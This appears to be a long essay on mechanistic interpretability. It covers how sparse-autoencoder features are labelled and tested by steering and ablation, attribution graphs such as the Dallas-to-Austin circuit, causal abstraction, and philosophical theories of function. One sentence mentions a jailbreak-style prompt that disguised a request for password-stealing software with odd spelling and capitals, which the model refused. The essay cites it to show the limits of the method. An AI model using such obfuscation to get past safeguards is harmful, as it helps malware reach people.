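One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and the words read from its decoder direction are also forms of "primary". Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The accurate output label is therefore something like "makes the model continue as if it had just read 'primary'", which can't be inferred from the decoder words alone. A latent in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", although none of the tokens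 that activate it most strongly are forms of that word. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Latents that affect the output only in certain contexts could score near zero on a single neutral prompt. The business and war feature might be one of them.

### Labels read from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe latents without using any activating text. They multiply the encoder row by the model's token embeddings to find the words that should activate a latent, and read the words it promotes from the decoder column as usual. They also multiply the decoder column by weights in the next attention layer. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. A latent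 can change the query or a key, and so affect which information reaches the current token, without promoting any word.

By their criteria, the words that a latent promotes form a coherent group for about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. For Gemma 2 2B, the share ranged from 10% to 50% under stricter and looser settings. One criterion is that the top ten words have similar spellings, which favours latents for a single word and its variants. The legal latent in Gemma 2 2B could fail this criterion because it promotes "jurors", "Lordships" and "courtroom", which are related in meaning but not spelling.

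Liu and Deng tested the predictions by ablation. They removed up to 100 coherent latents per layer, each on the passage that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the word it promoted most. As a control, they removed another latent that had no coherent word group but was active at the same position and had a decoder column of about the same length. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

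The comparison favours the coherent latents. The measured word was always the coherent latent's own top word, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect it. The change in the whole distribution over next words is a fairer measure, and by that measure the coherent latents still had much larger effects. But the passage was also the one on which the coherent latent was most active. Ablation removes zd, and the control matches only the length of d, so the experiment probably removed a longer vector for the coherent latent than for the control. Matching the length of zd would correct this.

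Many latents seem to affect attention. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% had queries that concentrated on a few other latents in at least one head, but only 10% did in Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Deng found that removing such latents changed the attention pattern in the predicted head far more than removing controls did. A label for one of these latents would have to mention where the model attends, which a list of promoted words can't show.

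Ablation removes a latent's contribution, which shows what the latent does once it is active but not which words activate it. The input half of a weight-based label therefore still needs the tests on text described earlier.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents matched their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

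A latent in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", which it normally completed with "coffin". When they steered the latent to −20, the model wrote about a "casket" instead, so the word changed but the meaning stayed the same. The original label therefore fits neither the latent's activations nor its effect on the output, and "words beginning with 'coff'" would describe both better.

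How well steering worked depended on several conditions:

- **Layer.** Steering worked best in the middle of the network. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little influence.
- **Strength.** With a tennis latent at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and only at strength 2 did it become tennis. Another coffee latent produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to fail. Some latents had no visible effect below 10.
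- **Context.** One latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A latent labelled as responding to exposure to hazards also fired on exposure in photography, and negative steering suppressed the word there too.

The finding about late layers seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who found the highest output scores there. Part of the difference may be that Arad and colleagues scaled strength to the strongest activation on the prompt, while Ronge and colleagues used fixed numbers. Among the coffee latents, activations grew with depth, so a fixed strength of 2 would be a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one.

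Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the examples don't indicate how common failures are. The steering results also come from single, randomly sampled continuations. At strength 1, the tennis latent may have made "tennis" more likely even though the model didn't sample the word. Plotting the probability of "tennis" against steering strength would show whether the effect is as erratic as it looks in the sampled texts.

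### How a real effect can mislead

An intervention can have a large, repeatable effect and still give the wrong idea of what the latent normally does. One reason is that it can produce activations that never occur without it. The funeral sentence contains no word with "coff", so the layer 29 latent was presumably inactive when the model chose its next word, and ablating it at that point would have changed nothing. An SAE latent's activation cannot be negative, so steering to −20 put the model in a state that no text would produce. The experiment still shows that the latent's direction affects the word "coffin".

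Parallel pathways can hide an effect. Suppose two latents, with activations a and b, both support "jurors", and a later layer raises the word's logit by

3 × min(1, a + b).

When both latents have an activation of 1, the logit rises by 3. Removing either one alone leaves the rise at 3, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Removing both brings the rise to zero. If both latents are inactive, steering either one to 1 raises the logit by 3, which makes each look like the cause. Ablation can also make a latent look too important, as with the latents Delisle and Tan studied, which cancel each other out.

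Successful steering also doesn't single out one latent, because several can have the same effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents similar to the direction a classifier uses to detect a behaviour tended to steer that behaviour about equally well. It also found that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not necessarily the best for steering it.

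The most misleading case is a direction that affects the output only when researchers patch it by copying its value from one run of the model into another. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) showing that patching a direction can produce the expected change even though the behaviour doesn't normally depend on it.

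Patching a direction that distinguishes legal text can raise the logit of "jurors" even in a network where legal text never makes "jurors" more likely. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for legal text and 0 for recipes, but later layers don't use it. Later layers add the second to the logit of "jurors", but it is 0 for all ordinary text. Legal text therefore gives (1, 0) and a recipe gives (0, 0). The legal vector has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), and the recipe vector has a component of 0. Copying the legal component into the recipe run changes the recipe's vector to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the logit of "jurors" by 0.5.

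Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing the diagonal component from the legal vector leaves (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the logit by 0.5. Patching the two numbers separately reveals the problem, because neither copy changes the output. The second number is 0 in both runs, so copying it leaves the vector as it was. Both interventions on the diagonal also gave the second number a value it never has on ordinary text, which is another warning sign.

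### Matching the claim to the experiment

Despite these failures, effects may still be a better basis for explanation than activation patterns. Two position papers argue for claiming less and stating what each claim assumes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three levels of claim. An associational claim is that a latent's activity correlates with a behaviour. An interventional claim is that changing the latent changes the behaviour on average over the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular prompt if the latent had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support claims at the next.

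On this view, a steering experiment identifies a way to control the output. It doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for the concept in the label. Showing that would require the effect to carry over to other kinds of text and to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The experiment also doesn't show that the latent is necessary, since another pathway might produce the same behaviour.

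Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims mostly unverifiable at present. This may be too pessimistic for simple cases, because researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a latent, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Researchers must still decide what to hold fixed. If later layers compensate for the missing latent, letting them respond will give a different answer about what the model would have written than freezing them at their original values.

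In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how one interprets common verbs. For example, the team treated "encodes" as a word that can suggest a strong causal claim, but some researchers may mean only that a classifier can detect the information.

Lin and Liu want papers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the causal claim. For a latent, two of these are that the dictionary has found the network's own units and that the latent doesn't break down into smaller ones. The experiments of Leask and colleagues count against both. For ablation, one assumption is that the intervention removed all of the relevant information. Lin and Liu also propose that a paper should say whether its claim is causal,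 name the strategy that supports it, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on four kinds of method to show the need for this. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five used a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. But Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding.

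In a second audit, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. Again neither coder found a dedicated section, but this material cannot show whether the body of a paper contains one, so the first audit is better evidence on that point despite its small size. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders, 19 to 26 papers substituted a measure for a stated assumption. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu accept that neither audit measures how common the problem is.

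A required section could also turn into boilerplate, as they acknowledge. It would be more useful if each assumption came with a result that would count against it. For the legal latent, the claim might read: "On these 200 passages from court judgments, ablating the latent reduced the lead of 'jurors' over 'spectators' by more than ablating control latents that contributed vectors of the same length. We assume that no other latent took over." Ablating the latent together with its nearest neighbours would test the assumption. A much larger reduction would count against it and would mean that the first experiment underestimated how much the model relies on the group, though the latent would still have an effect on those passages. If the first experiment had found no reduction, the same test could overturn the conclusion that the latent doesn't matter.

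## Placing the feature in a mechanism

Suppose ablation shows that the legal latent makes "jurors" more likely relative to "spectators". This shows that the latent has an effect, but not what part it plays in the model's ability to continue a court judgment. The latent might help the model recognise the kind of text, pass that information on from an earlier layer, or help to select a word once other components have identified the topic.

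The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the best-known account of such roles in his 1975 article "Functional Analysis". His method is to break down a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities of its parts, and to describe how the parts are organised to produce it. A factory can build a car although no worker in it can, because each worker does a simple task and the assembly line puts the tasks in order. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to the capacity being analysed, so it depends on which capacity we choose. The heart's function is to pump if we are analysing how the body circulates blood, but to make a thumping sound if we are analysing how the chest produces the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

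A causal-role claim therefore has to name a capacity of the model and describe how the parts work together to produce it. The label "legal terminology" does neither. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a label can leave out a feature's role. It examines how a small language model, given the letter N, completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts. A label for any of them would have to mention the word, but all that matters for the acronym is that it starts with D.

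A wrong label can also put a feature at the wrong step in a mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, they initially took one feature to represent sums that end in 5. It actually responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such sums always end in 5, so the example passages fitted both labels. But 7 + 8 also ends in 5 and should not activate the feature. The feature for 6 and 9 supplies input to the features for sums ending in 5, so the two labels describe successive steps. Ameisen and colleagues could correct the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can test a feature on every possible legal text.

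### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The method builds a replacement for the model out of features. These come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its features can replace a step of the computation. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

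An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Each edge runs from a source s to a target t and has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature fires if that total passes its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and a feature that promotes capitals in general has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4. The edges are 2 and 1.2. If the threshold is 2.5, neither source could activate the "Austin" feature alone, but together they do. A list of labels would not show this dependence.

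A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. In the graph for Dallas, features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model appears to use the two-step route through Texas and the direct route at the same time.

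Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that typically fires just before "Austin" but makes the word less likely. They suspect it helps regulate the model's confidence. Someone who labelled the feature from its activations alone could easily conclude that it makes "Austin" more likely.

### Groups made by hand

"Texas" in this account is a group of features. Lindsey and colleagues labelled each feature by looking at the text that activates it, then combined features with related meanings and similar roles into what they call supernodes. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning has little to do with its role on the Dallas prompt, though it could matter on a prompt about a Texan court.

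Grouping was necessary because the dictionary divides concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They tried to group features by clustering, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed, because which features belong together depends on the claim about the mechanism. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the interpretation of such graphs and includes the Dallas prompt among its tests, but presents its results as descriptive only.

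Researchers who group features by hand can choose groups that fit the explanation they expect. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the labels and groups before measuring any intervention's effects. They then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals and the "Austin" group but hardly affected the Texas group. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals led the model to complete the prompt with something other than a capital.

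They also replaced Texas with California. They identified a group of California features using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the intermediate step than inhibition alone, because damage to the model could make it stop saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers chose. When they substituted places that aren't US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

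These results support two contrastive explanations. The model outputs "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the Texas group is active, and "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a capital because the group that promotes capitals is active. But the experiments tested whole groups, so they don't show that each feature belongs in its group or has the right label. The intervention method also guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

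### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly. For the Haiku dictionary, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Attribution graphs represent the missing part as error nodes, which have edges to later features but no incoming edges, so nobody can trace what caused them. If an error node helps activate the Texas features, the graph can't explain that part of their activation. In another case, a prompt disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

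The error nodes make the graph's output match the model's on the original prompt, but the graph and the model can respond differently to an intervention. One layer after an intervention, its effects in the graph and in the model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over later layers.

The method also doesn't explain attention. It takes from the original model how much each token attends to the others and treats these amounts as fixed. It can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before.

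Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas circuit is one of these successes, so it shows only that researchers can sometimes find a feature's place in a mechanism.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The two-step account of the Dallas prompt is a small algorithm that finds the state Dallas is in and then that state's capital. Causal abstraction is a formal way of stating that a network carries out such an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network's internal state and then mapping the result to the algorithm gives the same answer as mapping first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

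Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, and compare the output with what the algorithm would produce after the same exchange. Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b first and then add c, or compute b + c first and then add a. Both methods give the right total, so researchers can't tell which one the network uses from its outputs on ordinary inputs.

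Suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and then on (4, 5, 7), where a + b is 9. If part of the network stores a + b, copying that part from the second run into the first should change the first total from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the part stores b + c instead, which is 12 in the second run, the total should become 1 + 12 = 13. If the part has no effect on the output, the total should stay at 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Replacing Texas with California was a similar test, except that the researchers themselves set the strength of the California features.

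The result depends on which mappings we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different internal states, that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

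A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network at some layer has only stored its three digits, a, b and c, side by side as the number 123, and later layers add them up. The network hasn't yet computed a + b or b + c, but a complex mapping can still translate 123 into "a + b = 3, c = 3, a = 1". If we change a + b to 9 and translate back, we get 183, and the later layers give 12, as the first algorithm predicts. A different mapping translates 123 into "b + c = 5, a = 1, c = 3". If we change b + c to 12 and translate back, we get 193, and the later layers give 13, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass because the mappings do the addition.

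Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. In their task, a language model completes a sentence about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. A complex mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists but not that it can be learned from limited data. However, these mappings also worked on test examples that were not used to train them.

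The usual restriction is to allow only linear mappings, so each variable must correspond to a set of directions in activation space. With this restriction, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. A linear mapping also couldn't extract a + b from the single number 123, because it could only rescale that number.

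But the restriction to linear mappings is justified only if the network represents the relevant variables linearly. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it is contested. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear mappings may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted ones find any variable we look for. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

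Even linear mappings can fit more than one algorithm. Suppose a network stores a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3 as separate numbers and outputs their sum. If we test the hypothesis that it computes a + b first, we can raise a + b from 3 to 9 by adding 3 to both a and b, and the output becomes 12, as predicted. If we test the hypothesis that it computes b + c first, we can raise b + c from 5 to 12 by adding 3.5 to both b and c, and the output becomes 13, also as predicted. Both hypotheses pass with linear mappings, although the network may add all three numbers at once. To make a convincing claim, researchers would therefore need to limit the mapping in advance, report how well the same kind of mapping does on an untrained network, and test rival algorithms as well as the favoured one.

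### A chip whose design we know

Nobody has a complete description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, so the Dallas account can't be checked against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that does have a complete description, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and early Atari game consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

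Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 processor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game when removed. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors perform simple operations, such as contributing to the addition of two bits, and a game fails if it needs the operation that was lost. Yet by the standards of an ablation study, it would be right to label one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" if *Donkey Kong* fails without it and the other games don't.

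The transistors' activity was misleading too. Some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also used a method that, like an SAE, describes activity as a sum of components that are never negative. Some components closely followed real signals in the chip, including its clock and its memory read/write signal, but these matches didn't show how the chip processes information.

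The analysis lacked a theory of the chip's organisation between the level of transistors and the level of games. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the result to control other units. These include registers, which hold data, and an arithmetic unit, which operates on the data. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. With this theory, we can say that a transistor helps to produce the carry when two bits are added, and work out which programs would fail without it. The game experiments also started from the wrong capacity. Running *Donkey Kong* requires nearly every kind of operation the chip can perform, so we can infer little from a failure about which one was lost. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

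*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. She has discovered that the video card is necessary for the display, but not how the computer works.

Nobody designed a language model's internal organisation, so unlike a chip, it may have no tidy hierarchy of modules to find. But interpretability researchers can write prompts that isolate a single step much more easily than Jonas and Kording could with three commercial games. The Dallas and Oakland prompts differ only in the city, so exchanging their states was informative.

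### Strategies from biology

If a network has no design documents, researchers have to discover how it is organised, much as biologists do with organisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a capacity down into simpler ones. Localisation assigns each of these to a part of the system. Recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the original capacity. The philosopher Marcin Rabiza also proposes using these strategies to explain neural networks.

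Kästner and Crook's main example is the circuit that detects curves in the vision model Inception v1. Chris Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families by what activates them, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors. They found that simple edge filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. To check that the detectors were not just recognising particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One member then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to images very much as the original did.

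This last step tests the organisation as well as the labels. Someone could label every neuron in the circuit correctly without knowing how they connect, but a hand-built network works only if the connections are right. Similar responses don't prove that the two networks work in exactly the same way, though they rule out many mistaken accounts. Lindsey and colleagues decomposed and localised the steps from Dallas to Austin but did not rebuild the circuit.

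Kästner and Crook reply to the objection that large models have too many parameters to explain by arguing that researchers need to describe patterns, which may recur, rather than every parameter. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm. They accept that the work is slow and expensive, but expect some findings to carry over from one model to another.

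### Too many capacities

Cummins's account faces a different objection. Every system has countless capacities, so almost any part has a causal-role function relative to one of them. A transistor in the 6502 contributes to the chip's capacity to start *Donkey Kong* and to its capacity to give off heat. The legal latent contributes to the length of the activation vector. If functions are this easy to assign, saying that a feature has one tells us very little.

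Cummins replied that some analyses are much more interesting than others. An analysis explains more if the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and if the whole's capacity depends heavily on how the parts are organised. The Dallas circuit meets these criteria fairly well. Recognising a city, representing its state and promoting capitals are each simpler than answering the question, and the answer depends on how they combine. By contrast, "the model writes legal words because it has a latent that promotes legal words" gives the part nearly the same capacity as the whole and leaves out organisation, so it is close to explaining sleep by a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

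These criteria separate informative analyses from trivial ones, but they don't distinguish what a part does from what it is for. Clouds have a clear role in the water cycle, in which simple processes combine to move water from the sea to the land. Producing rain is therefore a causal-role function of clouds, but few people would say that clouds exist to produce rain.

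## Saying what a feature is for

Saying that hearts are *for* pumping blood implies that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and that a heart that quivers without pumping is malfunctioning. Clouds produce rain, but they don't exist because they produce it, and a cloud that passes over without raining hasn't failed, so clouds are not *for* producing rain. Saying that something has a causal-role function implies neither that it exists because of its effect nor that it has failed if the effect is missing.

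If the legal latent in Gemma 2 2B is for making courtroom words more likely, that effect must help explain why training produced the latent's direction. We could then say that the latent misfires if it responds to an article about a tennis court. If the latent has no purpose, that response is just another thing it does, and an accurate label would have to mention it.

### Functions as past effects

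Larry Wright gave the best-known modern account of purpose in his 1973 article "Functions". Wright held that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Thumping is a consequence of having a heart, but we don't have hearts because they thump, so thumping isn't the heart's function.

Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas. The gas knocks him out before he can repair the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so on Wright's definition, releasing gas is its function. Similarly, if a ReLU neuron in a neural network has a negative total input on all the training text, it outputs zero on all of it. Small changes to the neuron's weights then make no difference to its output, so ordinary training doesn't change them. The neuron keeps outputting zero because it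 outputs zero, so Wright's definition would make that its function, even though it serves no purpose.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this problem by requiring a history of selection. In Millikan's account, a heart has the function of pumping because it descends, by copying, from earlier hearts whose pumping helped their owners survive and reproduce. Neander held that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The leak wasn't copied from earlier leaks, so it has no function. These accounts also explain how a part can fail. A heart malformed from birth is still supposed to pump, because its ancestors pumped. A part may even fail most of the time. Millikan's example was sperm, very few of which ever fertilise an egg.

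Training doesn't copy the parts of a network, so neither account applies to them directly. Justin Garson proposed a broader account, in which a part can also get its function from differential retention, meaning that a system kept this part rather than others because of what the part did. His main example is the developing brain, which strengthens some connections between neurons and eliminates others without copying any. Retention alone would be too loose a test, because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet lasting isn't the function of their hardness. Garson excludes the rocks by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and a rock's hardness doesn't affect whether its neighbours last.

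### Does training select?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight w by the rule

w → w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight carries the legal direction's activation to the logit of "jurors", and raising the weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.002. The slope is −0.2, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.02. The weight changes because of its effect on the loss, much as Wright's definition requires.

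Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that training gives weights functions, because configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to last, just as traits that help an organism reproduce are more likely to spread. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters, since both processes establish a goal and therefore a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

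A thought experiment in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) shows how much a network's training history explains. A bank's neural network rejects a mortgage application after giving the applicant a credit score of 550. The network has its particular weights because its makers trained it to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever then use teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive a state's meaning from its function, to explain how such a system could attribute a property to someone.

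Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious. They find it "less clear" that training is selection of the relevant kind, but note that designers' choices could count as selection, as they do for other artefacts. They also point out that on some leading theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning can give a state a function without any selection.

One objection is that selection requires competitors. Natural selection acts on many varied organisms, while training adjusts a single network. The slope only indicates what a slightly different network, which was never built, would have done.

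The best reply is to look for competition among the network's components. Suppose two components contribute a and b to the same logit, the right total is 1, and the loss is (1 − a − b)². The slope with respect to b is −2(1 − a − b). If both contributions are zero, the slope is −2. If a is already 0.9 and b is still zero, the slope is −0.2, so training pushes the second component only a tenth as hard. One component's success therefore reduces another's chances of developing, as Garson's account requires. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, mentions a related idea called the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network benefits from starting with a variety of structures because some will turn out to be useful during learning.

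The reply also answers the worry about networks that nobody built. The slope for a weight that carries a feature's activation to a logit is the activation multiplied by the slope for that logit, so it is zero on text where the feature is inactive. Whether training strengthens the weight therefore depends partly on what the feature did on the training text.

A second objection is that training also preserves by-products. The legal latent promotes "AssemblyCulture" and "InjectAttribute" as well as "jurors", and these programming terms may be promoted only because their output weights happen to overlap with the latent's direction. If training keeps useless effects as well as useful ones, we can't conclude that an effect is a feature's function just because the feature has that effect.

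That is true, but it is an objection to inferring functions carelessly from present effects, not to the idea of selected functions. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through a series of holes. If only the smallest balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would not. Likewise, if promoting "jurors" lowered the loss and promoting "AssemblyCulture" did not, only promoting "jurors" can be the legal direction's function. Applying this distinction requires evidence from training that the finished network doesn't contain.

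The objection most specific to feature labels is that training the language model never selected a latent, because the latent didn't exist until someone trained an SAE. The SAE's training favoured latents for helping to rebuild activations, not for promoting "jurors", so by the same reasoning as before, the latent's selected function is to help rebuild activations.

A defender can reply that the claim is about the direction in the language model, and the latent is only a means of finding it. Similarly, the heart's function doesn't depend on its having been discovered by dissection. The reply works if the latent matches something that existed before the SAE, and the checks across seeds and dictionary sizes help show whether it does. If a latent appears in only one dictionary, it is hard to say what the language model's training could have selected. If the unit is a plane that several latents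 divide up arbitrarily, the plane may have a function although none of the latents does.

### Information, use and error

A feature that has a function can fail to perform it, and many philosophers think this possibility of error is part of what makes an internal state a representation. Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned this idea into a test for language models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) report that her test has three criteria. To represent a property, a pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

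The legal latent meets the first criterion if people can tell from its activation whether a text is legal. It meets the second if ablating it removes that information and so makes the model worse at continuing legal text. The third criterion needs a standard of correctness, which information alone doesn't supply. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

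Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion, the possibility of error, is needed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a condition that a good theory of representation should satisfy, not as something that determines what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* omits the criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls it redundant for its own purposes. The criterion still matters to someone writing labels, because it determines whether an unexpected activation counts as an error in the label or in the feature.

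A standard of correctness can come from a task instead of a history. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost matches an algorithm. If part of the network treats two inputs as the same where the algorithm treats them as different, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them. That may help explain why the network gives a wrong answer. But someone must first choose the right algorithm, and a network can match more than one.

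If the standard does come from training, it may have little to do with the world outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions such as stating facts correctly. Suppose a novel contains a parody of a court judgment, and the legal latent helps the model predict the next word, "jurors". The latent would meet the standard of prediction, but because there was no court, it would be wrong if it represented real proceedings.

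Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a link to the world in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by criteria that often include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. A false answer then fails by the standard that shaped the model. But this argument is about whole answers. To show that the legal latent acquired a world-involving function, one would also have to show that this training kept or changed the latent because doing so made answers truer.

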